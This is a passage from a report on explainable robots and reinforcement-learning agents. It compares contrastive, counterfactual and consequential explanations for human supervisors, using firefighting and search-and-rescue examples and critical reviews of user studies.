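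People do not always want to name a foil either. Valmeekam and colleagues had 35 students choose a plan for a delivery task and then showed them a different plan, which looked faulty given what they knew. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 20 asked why the system had suggested its plan, and 12 asked why it had not suggested theirs. Among those who got the contrastive answer and then a second piece of information, 83% accepted the system's plan, compared with 42% of those who got everything at once. The groups were small, and the students had chosen their own groups. Receiving the information in two steps may also have mattered more than the contrast.

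Designers can also restrict contrastive explanations to decisions with exactly two options. The firefighting robot either makes a decision or leaves it to its supervisor, so there is only one foil to consider. This works as long as the supervisor has the same two options in mind. A leader choosing between A and B on the robot's screen may also be considering a third option, such as calling in another team.

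### Whether contrast helps people

The least favourable evidence comes from *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022), which explained whole policies instead of single decisions. Participants saw a decision tree (a diagram of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer) and a robot's position in a maze, and had to predict the robot's next move. Every branch of the complete tree ended in a move, while some branches of the contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice". Alice was a player whose simple strategy the participants had memorised: go up in one half of the maze, go down in the other, and stay put if blocked.

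Each participant used both versions, with small trees of four or five endpoints and large ones of nine or ten. The researchers recruited 87 people and excluded 36 for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who can read such diagrams.

| Size of the trees | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Faster | Rated easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 86% | 80% | No clear difference | Complete |
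| Complete small, contrastive large | 83% | 72% | Complete | Complete |
| Complete large, contrastive small | 84% | 92% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Both large | 90% | 80% | Complete | No clear difference |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The complete tree was better on speed or perceived difficulty whenever it was no larger than the contrastive one, and it was never significantly worse. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's strategy in mind took extra effort. Almost everyone could recall the strategy when asked, so the difficulty was probably in applying it rather than remembering it.

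Unlike the answer about A and B, this contrastive tree does not meet Lipton's condition, because it shows where the robot's behaviour differs from Alice's but gives no cause for the difference. The result is evidence against describing a policy by comparing it with another one that people have to remember. It is weaker evidence about a short answer to a question in which the supervisor has just named the foil.

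Winikoff tested these shorter, contrastive explanations. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses after removing those that were careless or inconsistent.

People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who received full ones. For the drone, the median trust rating was 3.67 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.17 with full ones, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. But the contrastive group did not rate its explanations as better, and it reported better understanding in only one of the six situations. Neither type of explanation produced more trust than no explanation. In two situations, people with full explanations were less confident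 that the system had acted correctly than people with none.

When all participants compared the two types, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. Winikoff suspects that the contrastive explanations sometimes used the wrong foil. For example, when the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula, which explains why it did not toss the pancake. Anyone wondering why it flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was done, which only the full explanation mentioned.

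The same problem probably affected one of the drone situations. A drone with a low battery had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station. Its contrastive explanation was that it was flying there instead of charging because it had not yet reached the station. A supervisor would more likely want to know why it was not guiding the rescuer. Most participants preferred the full explanation, which, unlike the contrastive one, mentioned the low battery.

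The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Narayanan and colleagues measured how quickly and accurately people could predict a robot, whereas Winikoff measured mostly trust and opinion. Every system in Winikoff's study behaved correctly, so more trust was appropriate, but the results do not show whether a contrastive explanation would help a supervisor notice a fault. Length also matters, because Winikoff's contrastive explanations were usually much shorter than the full ones, whereas Narayanan and colleagues included pairs of equal size and found no advantage for the contrastive explanations in those pairs.

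Contrastive explanations may be more useful for other tasks. Winikoff cites a study of self-driving cars in which they did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary answers to "why", but did help people decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss. Narayanan and colleagues cite another study, in which people were better at choosing between two policies when they saw a summary of where the policies disagreed than when they saw a complete summary of each. A team leader deciding between two rankings for the rescue robot faces a similar choice.

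For explanations of single actions, Winikoff advises designers to make sure the foil matches what the user expected, for instance by letting the user state it. A drone operator who asks "Why are you going to the charging station instead of guiding the rescuer?" should hear about the battery.

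## Counterfactual explanation: what would have changed the choice

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the situation or settings that would have led the robot to choose differently. It has the form "If P had been the case, I would have done Q." If a drone leaves a rescuer because its battery is low, P is a battery level at which it would have stayed, and Q is guiding the rescuer. An operator who hears only that the battery is low does not know how much more charge the drone needed to stay.

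A full battery would have changed the drone's choice, but so might a few per cent more charge, which is the more informative answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, therefore describe the ideal counterfactual as one that alters the values as little as possible while still producing the other result. Suppose x is the actual situation, f(x) is the robot's output and y′ is a different output. The search is then for the situation x′ that

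minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

where d measures how far apart two situations are. With a learned model, programs often look for an approximate answer instead. The original method, which *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) summarises, minimises a sum of two penalties:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first penalty grows as the output gets further from y′, and the second grows as x′ gets further from x. The weight λ sets how much the first penalty counts relative to the second. The program only has to try inputs and observe outputs, so the method also works for a robot whose policy nobody can inspect.

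### The search on a firefighting score

In the firefighting example, there were 50 minutes left, the temperature was high and the victim was far from the fire source. The moral sensitivity score was 3.97, so the robot with a threshold of 3.5 left the decision to its supervisor. It would have decided by itself if the score had been at least 0.47 lower. Any one of three changes would have lowered the score enough.

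| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| 60 minutes left instead of 50 | 3.47 |
| Temperature below the safety threshold | 2.06 |
| Victim close to the fire source | 3.49 |

Distance had by far the smallest bar in the feature attribution, yet changing the distance alone would have changed the decision. The attribution compared the victim's distance with an assumed average halfway between near and far, so it included only half of the coefficient of 0.48. In the counterfactual, the distance changes from far to near, which lowers the score by the full 0.48 and just covers the gap to the threshold. If the threshold were 3.4, this change would not be enough, but the bar for distance would be the same. A supervisor who reads the bars as a ranking of what could have changed the decision may therefore dismiss a factor that would have changed it.

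Unlike the bars, counterfactuals also depend on the threshold. The robot with a threshold of 5.0 decides by itself in this situation. Temperature and distance already have the values that push the score up, so the only single change that would make the robot leave the decision to the supervisor is a time below 29.4 minutes.

The designers' definition of d determines which of the three changes in the table is smallest. As *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out, the scales of different features rarely map onto each other in a meaningful way. There is no natural way to decide whether a change of ten minutes is bigger than a drop in temperature from above the safety threshold to below it. If the robot only counts how many features change, the three changes are equally small.

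### Situation, settings and actions

All three of these counterfactuals change the situation. A counterfactual can also change the supervisor's settings, as in "If the threshold had been 4, I would have decided by myself." The counterfactuals Zhang tested concerned the supervisor's priorities. If the supervisor is allowed to change the setting, such a message also shows how to get a different decision.

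Some researchers also call an explanation counterfactual if it describes what would have happened had the robot acted differently. Gajcin and colleagues give the example of a walking robot that justifies turning left by showing that it would have fallen into a hole if it had kept going straight. This helps a supervisor judge the choice, but it gives no condition under which the robot would have gone straight. It predicts the outcome of an option the robot did not take, so it is closer to a consequential explanation. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) lists the two questions separately: what if the robot had acted differently, and what if the state had been different?

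### Which changes are useful

In the firefighting example, nobody can add ten minutes to the time before collapse, but the supervisor may be able to affect the temperature. In the simulation that Verhagen and colleagues used, the temperature returns to around the safety threshold if the robot has extinguished more than 80% of the fires when 25 minutes remain. The score also depends on the time remaining, so by then it would be 6.47 − 1.25 − 1.91 = 3.31 instead of 2.06. The robot would still decide by itself, but by a much smaller margin than the original counterfactual suggested.

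Another problem with the change in time is that ten minutes is more than was needed. The temperature passes the safety threshold only when 50 minutes remain, so a minute earlier it was still low and the score was 6.47 − 2.55 − 1.91 = 2.01. One more minute would therefore have changed the decision. The search arrived at ten because it changed the time while holding the temperature fixed, which produced a situation that cannot occur. To avoid such mistakes, a robot needs a causal model, a description of which facts influence which others, so that it can work out all the effects of a change.

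The supervisor cannot move the fire source either, but may know that the robot has the wrong location for it. If the fire actually started in the office next to the victim, the counterfactual about distance shows that this error determined who made the decision. A change the supervisor cannot make can therefore still help them check the robot. Marfil and colleagues, following earlier work, do not expect people to change the robot's situation, and require only that the altered situation and action be physically possible. That is a sensible minimum for checking a decision, but a supervisor who wants the next decision to go differently also needs to know which changes they can make.

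### The difference from a contrastive explanation

A counterfactual explanation changes the facts until the robot chooses the foil, as in "If B had been near, I would have gone to B", whereas a contrastive explanation cites an actual difference, such as "A is nearer than B". In this example, each explanation suggests the other, because B would rank ahead on injury if there were no difference in distance.

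This does not always work. The robot chose the lightly hurt A over the unhurt D because A was hurt and both were near. If D had also been lightly hurt, the two would have tied, so the robot would have preferred D only if D had been hurt worse than A. The contrastive answer omits this condition. The counterfactual omits the fact that D is unhurt, although a supervisor could infer from it that D is not hurt worse than A.

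*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses the term "contrastive explanation" differently from this report, for an explanation that names features for which at least one change would alter the output. In the firefighting example, the time left meets this condition because 60 minutes would have changed the decision, even though 55 minutes would not have if the temperature had stayed high. The paper sets a stricter condition for a counterfactual, which must guarantee a different output at all the nearest points it describes. Both kinds of explanation concern altered inputs, so this report classes both as counterfactual.

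### An experiment with changed inputs

The label matters for interpreting an experiment in Wu's thesis, *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting* (2024). Wu added explanations that the thesis calls contrastive to the firefighting robot's bar charts. A program generated them by breadth-first search, trying smaller combinations of changes before larger ones until it found inputs that would have led to the opposite decision. Wu's poster, *Contrastive explanations for firefighting robots*, describes these as the "minimal changes needed" to reach that decision.

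This is a counterfactual search, so the experiment is evidence about counterfactual explanations. The explanations were incomplete, however, because they showed the changed values without the decision that would have followed. Participants had to work out for themselves whether the robot would have decided alone or left the decision to them.

Wu recruited 40 university students through personal contacts. Each supervised a robot in a simulated burning building with 14 offices and 11 injured people, and could override its decisions. Half saw only the charts, and the other half also saw the changed values.

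| Measure | Charts only | Charts and changed values | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's capacity (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.82 | .029 |
| Trust in its morality (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 5.39 | .55 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.59 | .97 |
| Rate of overriding the robot | 6% | 1.6% | .092 |

Only the increase in capacity trust was statistically significant, and that result depends on the choice of test. Wu expected both trust and satisfaction to rise, and the p-values for capacity trust and satisfaction are consistent with one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would give a p-value of about .06 for capacity trust, just short of significance, and about .06 instead of .97 for satisfaction, which fell. The evidence that the changed values lowered satisfaction is therefore about as strong as the evidence that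 they raised capacity trust.

Wu also seems to have used the wrong version of the Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks instead of averages. Wu compared separate groups, but the reported figures fit the version for paired measurements, such as the same people before and after training. For age, the test statistic is zero although the groups were almost identical. In the version for separate groups, a zero would mean that their ages did not overlap at all. The mistake probably matters little for capacity trust, because an ordinary two-sided comparison of the averages also gives a p-value of about .06.

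In the abstract, Wu reports lower satisfaction and fewer disagreements with the robot, and suggests that people may have disagreed less because they understood it better. The results section does not report either difference as significant, and the experiment did not measure understanding. People may also have overridden the robot less because they trusted it more and checked it less. In the conclusion, Wu is more cautious and calls for a larger sample.

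### How robots find counterfactuals

Wu's program had a formula with a few inputs to search. Many robots instead run on a behaviour tree, a diagram of small steps that check a condition or carry out an action. The branches determine the order of the steps and what the robot tries if one fails. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, convert such a tree into a causal model, adding what the designers know about how facts in the robot's surroundings influence each other. When someone asks "Why A and not B?", the program does the following:

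1. It restores the recorded situation at the time of the decision.
2. It changes one fact or earlier step and works out the effects on everything that depends on it.
3. If the result is now B, it keeps the change as an explanation.
4. If no single change leads to B, it tries two at once, and so on up to a set limit.

The model treats the same fact at different times as separate items, so an explanation can refer to something that happened several steps earlier. The user can also ask why that earlier fact held, to trace a decision back to its origin.

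In one example, a robot leads memory exercises and ends a task after a wrong answer. A caregiver asks why it did not repeat the sequence instead. The robot answers that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. This answer gives a contrastive explanation followed by a counterfactual one, so a robot can easily give both.

To test the method, Love and colleagues altered one starting fact in a simulation, observed where the robot's behaviour first changed, and asked the program to explain the change. The altered fact appeared among the explanations in all 687 usable runs with randomly built trees and in all 196 with the memory exercise. Each search took at most 1.3 seconds. However, the program had an accurate model of each simulation, and the method assumes that nothing happens by chance. In a burning building, a robot would lack such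 a model and chance would affect what happened.

The researchers gave the same information to two language models small enough to run on their own computer. Depending on the model and the instructions, the altered fact appeared in 6% to 53% of the explained runs. Both models were far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

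A learned policy has no tree to convert, but the software library by Gajcin and colleagues includes methods for such policies that search only situations the robot could reach. One looks ahead from the present for actions that would lead to a different decision. Another goes back several steps and replays the past with different actions. In a simulated bike-sharing network, these methods took an average of 35 and 71 seconds per explanation, respectively, and every situation they found was plausible. A neural network that generates counterfactuals directly needed less than a millisecond after many hours of training, but 18% of its situations broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. During a rescue, a supervisor may have no time for the slower methods and no way to recognize the impossible situations the faster one produces.

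The number of people around a robot in a public space keeps changing, and the list of possible explanations grows as more people appear. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2024), in *Towards Explainable Proactive Robot Interactions for Groups of People in Unstructured Environments*, demonstrated this using a camera in an office hallway in place of a robot. The system decided to attract the attention of one of three people. It produced 11 explanations when asked why it had made that decision, including that the robot was not already busy, but two when asked why it had not picked another particular person.

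The changes in either explanation would have meant that the robot was already in a group with that person. To learn why the robot had not tried to attract that person's attention, a user had to ask more precisely, and then no single change was enough. For example, the person would have had to look at the camera and also be easier for the system to detect. Naming a foil shortens the list, but the foil must be precise to get the answer the user wants.

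### Whether people benefit

The same researchers later put a real robot in the entrance hall of a university building for four days. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà report on 92 people who came up to it and took a short test on its screen. Everyone saw a picture and description of the robot's last decision. One group saw only this, while a second also saw a reason, such as "because they were looking at me". A third group saw the reason and a counterfactual, for instance that the robot would have addressed person B if person A had not been looking at it. Everyone then had to predict what the robot would do if another person, Bob, were present.

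A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. The average was 0.06 without a reason, 0.23 with a reason, and 0.03 with a reason and a counterfactual. In the researchers' regression analysis, people given only a reason did significantly better than either other group, and adding the counterfactual removed the benefit. But scores varied widely within each group of about 30 people, and differences of 0.17 and 0.20 would not be significant in a simple comparison of averages. The safest conclusion is that adding a counterfactual did not visibly help people predict the robot.

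Love and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have been too much to take in. It may also have misled people about the robot's priorities. Someone who reads that the robot would have addressed C if C had been more engaged might think that it preferred C and settled for A. A team leader could likewise read "If B had been near, I would have gone to B" and assume that the robot will fetch B as soon as it can, when it will actually keep fetching near victims first.

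Counterfactuals may be more useful to people who want to change what a system does. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) built a program that explains what automated homes and offices do. It takes the outcome the user expected as the foil and works out which changes would have produced it. If the user can control some of these changes, it discards those they cannot. It then ranks the remaining options by how few changes they require, how recently the relevant states last occurred, how few side effects they would have and how unusual the present state is.

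In their example, Alice walks into her living room and finds the lamp on, although she wanted the room dark. The program excludes changes to the weather or the time of day, and its explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. Alice can empty the room only by leaving it. Limiting explanations to changes a person can control is therefore not enough, because such a change may still defeat the person's purpose.

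Trapp and colleagues showed 17 people six illustrated scenes in which a device did something surprising. For each scene, participants ranked three options, which were a causal explanation giving the reason for what happened, a counterfactual explanation, and no explanation. Neither type was the clear favourite. Participants rated the wording of causal explanations higher (4.24 out of 5, against 2.94 for counterfactual ones), but rated the content of counterfactual explanations slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53). They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change the situation and the explanation named something they could do.

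This fits the idea that a supervisor needs a short reason during an emergency and a counterfactual when adjusting the robot, but the evidence is limited. Causal explanations did especially well in the first two scenes, so participants may have needed time to get used to counterfactual wording. The study also measured what people liked, not whether they could predict or correct the system.

### Too many alternatives, and misleading ones

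A common objection to counterfactual explanations is that several are often equally good. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) calls this the Rashomon effect and notes that it is unclear which or how many of them a user should see. The choice can influence what the supervisor does. If the robot mentions only the time left, its decision seems unavoidable, but if it mentions the temperature, the supervisor may consider putting out fires.

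Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals in many situations instead of only the nearest. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* joins all the nearest ones with "or". The firefighting robot would then report that it would have decided by itself with more time, a lower temperature or a shorter distance. Three alternatives are manageable, but the behaviour-tree method sometimes found 37 for a single question, and a list that long has to be cut. Keeping only changes the supervisor can make would shorten it, but would also remove facts the supervisor might want to check, such as the location of the fire source.

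Critics can also object that the nearest alternative may be unrealistic, but there is some evidence that people can still learn from it. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) found that people doing an abstract task learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. Firefighters, however, know a lot about fires, so a situation that could never occur may confuse them or make them distrust the robot, and an abstract task would not reveal this.

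A true counterfactual can also mislead a supervisor who takes it for a general rule. With 50 minutes left, the robot would have decided by itself if the temperature had been low. But with 20 minutes left and the victim still far from the fire source, the score at a low temperature is 6.47 − 1.00 − 1.91 = 3.56, so the robot leaves the decision to the supervisor. The robot could prevent this misunderstanding by adding that the counterfactual holds only while at least 21.2 minutes remain.

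One counterfactual may also fit more than one policy. "If B had been near, I would have gone to B" is true of both the robot with the strict ranking and the robot that adds up points. A supervisor who can choose which change to ask about could tell them apart by asking what would have happened if B had been easy to free.

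## Consequential explanation: what will follow

A consequential explanation, unlike a counterfactual one, describes what will follow from the decision, such as how long B will have to wait. One reason supervisors may need this is that a decision's effects can be delayed. In a simulated pandemic, van der Waa and colleagues found that experts felt in control when the effects of their choices appeared quickly, but felt less control and less responsibility when the effects came much later. Zhang therefore proposed that a robot should describe such effects before they happen.

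### Three meanings of the term

Researchers use the label for three kinds of message, which answer different questions.

In a behaviour forecast, the robot tells the supervisor what it will do next under the current settings. In Zhang's design, the robot shows the leader two example victims and reports which it would rescue under the leader's ranking. The leader can check whether the ranking has the intended effect, but does not learn what will happen to either victim.

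An outcome forecast describes the expected results of the robot's course of action, for instance that A will be outside in six minutes and B will wait another twenty minutes without treatment.

A consequential explanation lists the possible good and bad results of each option. In a simulation by Verhagen and colleagues, a firefighting robot sometimes finds a mildly injured victim in a burning office, and someone must choose whether to extinguish the fire or evacuate the victim first. When the robot extinguished the fire first, iron sometimes fell from the roof and blocked the exit, and when it evacuated the victim first, the fire sometimes spread. The explanation would list both risks for the supervisor without predicting which will occur.

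Technical work has concentrated on outcomes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies methods that justify an action by its expected results. It lists 16 works that describe future states, 10 that describe future rewards, five that describe sequences of states and actions, and only one that describes a future action alone.

### Simulating two plans

An early method for outcome forecasts came from TNO. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, designed it for robots that have learned a policy from rewards. It answers questions about a fact and a foil by comparing what each would lead to:

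1. Simulate the robot's policy. A transition model T gives the probability of each next state after an action. The program looks up the robot's action in the present state, takes the most likely next state, and repeats this for a set number of steps.
2. Translate the result. The robot may store only coordinates and numerical rewards, so small classifiers convert each state into concepts such as "next to a wall", and each action into outcomes such as "in a trap". Designers mark the outcomes as good or bad.
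3. Turn the supervisor's question into a second policy, the foil policy.
4. Simulate and translate the foil policy in the same way.
5. Report the differences between the two paths.

The third step uses the robot's learned values. Q_t(s, a) is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its own policy afterwards. The program adds a bonus, Q_I, to the actions the supervisor asked about:

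Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

The foil policy picks the action with the highest Q_f. The bonus must therefore outweigh whatever the foil action loses. (The paper's printed formula for the bonus subtracts the two rewards in the wrong order for this, and would penalise a foil that is worse than the robot's choice.)

In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. A smaller grid is enough to follow the calculation:

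| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Clear | Clear | Victim |
| **Centre** | Smoke | Blocked | Weak floor |
| **Bottom** | Robot | Clear | Clear |

The robot loses one point for each move, another two for entering the smoke and another eight for entering the weak floor, and it earns 20 for reaching the victim. It has learned to go up and then right, which earns 20 − 4 − 2 = 14 points. The leader asks why it does not go right and then up, which would earn 20 − 4 − 8 = 8.

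| Square | Robot's preferred action | Foil action | Foil action with a bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Up: 14 | Right: 12 | 15 |
| Bottom middle | Left: 13 | Right: 11 | 14 |
| Bottom right | Left: 12 | Up: 10 | 13 |

Going right from the start has a value of 12, not 8, because Q_t measures the value of one move followed by the robot's own policy. Here, the robot would turn round and take the smoky route. With a bonus on the first move alone, the simulated robot would therefore step right and come straight back. With a bonus on all three moves, it follows the leader's route to the weak floor, then its own policy up to the victim.

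Both paths reach the victim in four moves, so the comparison leaves that result out. The remaining differences are smoke on the robot's route and a weak floor on the leader's. The paper offers two ways to report them. One gives only the consequences unique to the robot's policy, here the smoke, so the leader would hear the one drawback of the robot's route but not the reason for choosing it. The other gives the differences in both directions: "My route goes through smoke, but yours would cross a weak floor."

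In the full method, the bonus shrinks with distance d from the robot's present position, by a factor of e^(−(d/σ)²), where the designers choose σ. The foil policy therefore gradually turns back into the robot's own. If σ is two moves, the bonus in the bottom right square falls from 3 to 1.1, which is less than the gap of 2 it has to close. The simulated robot would then move back and forth between the last two squares of the bottom row, and the explanation would leave out the weak floor.

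### The survey

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for their own grid. The explanations covered either the robot's next action or its whole policy, and either gave only the contrast with the second-best option or listed all the consequences. Participants chose the explanation in each pair that better helped them understand the robot, then reported which properties had guided their choices. They preferred explanations that addressed the policy and gave ample information.

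The researchers note that the best next move was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The survey also recorded preferences and did not test whether participants could predict what the robot would do. Still, explaining the next move could seem just as trivial in a rescue, where a leader can see on the screen that the robot is heading for A, but not that it will keep fetching nearby victims while B waits.

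### From one path to probabilities

The most likely path can still be quite unlikely. If each move succeeds with probability 0.9, there is only a 35% chance that the first ten all succeed. The path also leaves out any danger with a probability below one half. If the weak floor gave way one time in four, the simulated robot would cross it safely every time, and only the label "weak floor" would warn the leader.

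Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, criticise the TNO method on this ground. They also object that it needs a fully known model of the environment, which is less fair, because the 2018 paper allows for a learned one. Their own method does without simulated paths. It learns directly how likely an event is at each future step:

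E_h(s, a) = probability that the event happens h steps from now, if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy

A test of this kind of forecast used a simulated taxi that can run out of fuel and gets stuck in traffic on 10% of its moves. With ten units of fuel, the forecast shows the taxi probably picking up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and dropping them off at step 9 or 10. With nine units, it shows the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger no earlier than step 18. Someone who compares the two forecasts can see how much fuel the taxi needs before it will go straight to the passenger.

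In another situation, the taxi moves south, and the forecast gives a probability of about 0.5 that it will run out of fuel at step 6. The taxi takes this risk because the alternative route is longer and involves refuelling. Its learned value for moving south is a single number, which doesn't show the risk. A supervisor of a rescue robot would want to know about an even chance of losing it, and might raise the penalty for running out of power.

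Other methods in the survey divide the expected result differently. Reward decomposition splits it by type of reward, so a robot could show how much of a route's value comes from reaching the victim and how much it loses through delay or damage. A simpler method, by Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew, records for each state how likely the robot is to reach its goal and how many steps it will take. The robot can then answer questions such as "How likely are you to get there within eight steps?"

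### When the robot does not know where the victim is

These methods assume the robot knows its situation, but a search robot does not know where the missing person is. Researchers model such tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). The robot keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it with every observation.

In *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024) let the supervisor of a search robot propose a different path, for example by drawing it on a screen. In their first case, finding the hidden target earns 500 points and visiting a place of interest earns 3. The program calculates how often each of these events will happen under the robot's policy and on the supervisor's path, averaging over the target's possible locations and giving later events less weight.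 It then multiplies these figures by the points to get the value of each plan.

| | Robot's policy | Supervisor's path |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the place of interest | 0.036 | 0.684 |
| Finds the target | 0.731 | 0.296 |
| Value in points | 366 | 150 |

In the run described, the supervisor's path led directly to the corner where the target was. That path would have scored 334 points and the robot scored only 270, but the robot's policy was better given what anyone knew at the start. A leader who saw only the result might conclude that the robot had planned badly.

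Kraske and colleagues suggest telling the supervisor that the robot's policy finds the target "about twice as often". But their figures give later events less weight, so they can't be read as frequencies. The figures are consistent with a grid of 25 squares in which each further move reduces an event's weight by 5%. The supervisor's path crosses nine of those squares, so it would find the target 36% of the time. The robot's searches did not end for lack of battery, so it must have found the target practically every time, which is nearly three times as often as the supervisor's path would.

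The comparison also puts the supervisor at a disadvantage because it keeps the proposed path fixed whatever the robot detects, while the robot's policy responds to every signal. A person who had drawn that path would probably change course on hearing a voice. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Is a forecast an explanation?

People often explain what they do by what they hope to achieve. "I'm going to A to get him out before the roof falls" is a good explanation, although it refers only to the future. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour are of this kind. If an agent acts to bring about the results it expects, those results are its reasons for acting.

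The objection to consequential explanations is that an explanation should give causes, following Lewis's definition, quoted by Zhang, of an explanation as information about an event's causes. An outcome cannot cause a choice that came before it. A forecast can still explain a choice if the robot estimated the outcome beforehand and used that estimate to choose. The rescue robot with the strict ranking compares distances and never calculates how long B will wait. "B will wait another twenty minutes" may be true and important, but it does not explain why the robot went to A.

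A correct forecast can also fail to explain the choice. The self-driving vehicle that follows arrows could correctly forecast that a right turn will lead to its destination, but a left turn would lead there too. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022) describe a robot whose move has a 60% chance of leading to a goal worth −50 points. The robot makes the move mainly because of the remaining chance of reaching a goal worth 80, so a forecast of the most likely outcome would make the choice look senseless.

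The method of Nashed and colleagues looks for the future values that cause the choice. In a study, 189 participants watched clips of a simulated car and ranked seven explanations of its manoeuvres. Explanations based on the current situation ranked first and those based on future values second, ahead of explanations based on rewards or on the probabilities of events. The first-place result is doubtful, however, because participants saw two explanations based on the current situation and the analysis counted whichever they ranked higher, while they saw only one based on future values. When Nashed and colleagues compared the explanations individually, the best of each kind did equally well.

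Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues argue in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) that a forecast of what the user's preferred action would have led to does not tell the user why the robot did something else. They add a reverse model, which starts from the result the user wanted and works back to the situation the robot would have needed. Seventy people watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object, and had to identify the cause. Those who also saw counterfactual explanations, images showing the situation the robot had needed, understood its behaviour significantly better. No group saw only a forecast, so the study does not measure how far forecasts fall short.

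Learned policies raise a further difficulty. A robot may store only one number for each action, such as an expected reward of 8. That number is the same for a certain reward of 8 and for an 80% chance of 10. Yau and colleagues prove that when several policies are equally good, nobody can work out from the stored values which future the robot was counting on. Their solution is to record this during training. Each time the robot updates the value of an action, it also updates a map, H, of how often it expects to visit each later state and take each action there. Multiplying these expected visits by their rewards and adding them up gives back the value:

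Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[s′, a′] × R(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all later states s′ and actions a′. The equation holds exactly for a robot that stores its values in a table and starts with every entry at zero. It is not guaranteed to hold exactly for neural networks, though the researchers found that the method worked in practice.

The map shows what the robot expected to happen, which can differ from what would really happen. The researchers trained one blackjack player on a small, fixed set of games, and it stopped drawing cards too early because it had learned to overestimate its chance of going over 21. A simulation of real games would have given the correct odds but would not have shown why the player stopped.

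A forecast explains a robot's decision if the robot would have chosen differently had the forecast been different. The search robot of Kraske and colleagues passes this test because it chooses its policy by the same expected values that appear in the explanation. The TNO method fails if the program learns its transition model separately from the policy, because an error in that model would change the message but not the robot's behaviour. The list of possible results given by Verhagen's firefighting robot also fails. That robot uses a moral sensitivity score to decide who should make a decision, and the formula for the score doesn't include consequences. The list informs the supervisor about the decision to be made but doesn't explain why the robot passed it on.

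A forecast that fails the test can still be what the leader most needs. The leader can decide to send a second team to B knowing only that B will wait twenty minutes. But a leader who wants the robot to stop making such choices must know that it ranks distance first, which a forecast of B's waiting time doesn't show.

### Wrong forecasts

The accuracy of a forecast depends on the model that produces it. Ruggeri and colleagues estimate each future step directly because small errors in a simulated path accumulate with each step. Their forecasts were still sometimes far off. Compared with exact calculations, the typical error was under three percentage points, but the largest error for the probability of a drop-off averaged 12 points for actions the taxi chose and 44 points for those it did not. For ordinary moves, the largest errors averaged 28 and 78 points. Refuelling was the only event for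 which forecasts were slightly less accurate for the chosen actions.

A robot has the least experience with the options it avoids, and those are the options a supervisor asks about. Its forecast for the supervisor's alternative is therefore more likely to be badly wrong than the forecast for its own plan, although both appear with equal confidence. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest adding confidence intervals in future work.

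A single result rarely proves a forecast wrong. If the robot gives B an 80% chance of surviving the wait and B dies, the estimate may still have been sound. Checking it takes many rescues or a simulation. Some forecasts also turn out false because people act on them. For example, if the robot predicts that B will wait twenty minutes, the leader may send another team that reaches B sooner.

### Who chooses the consequences

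Every action has many effects, and someone has to select the few that appear in the message. In the firefighting experiment, the researchers wrote the lists by hand beforehand from their knowledge of the task. With automatic methods, designers make this choice earlier. The TNO method can report only outcomes for which designers have trained a classifier, and Ruggeri's taxi forecasts only the events its designers defined. If nobody defined "victim left without treatment" as an outcome, B's wait will not appear in any forecast, however accurate the model is.

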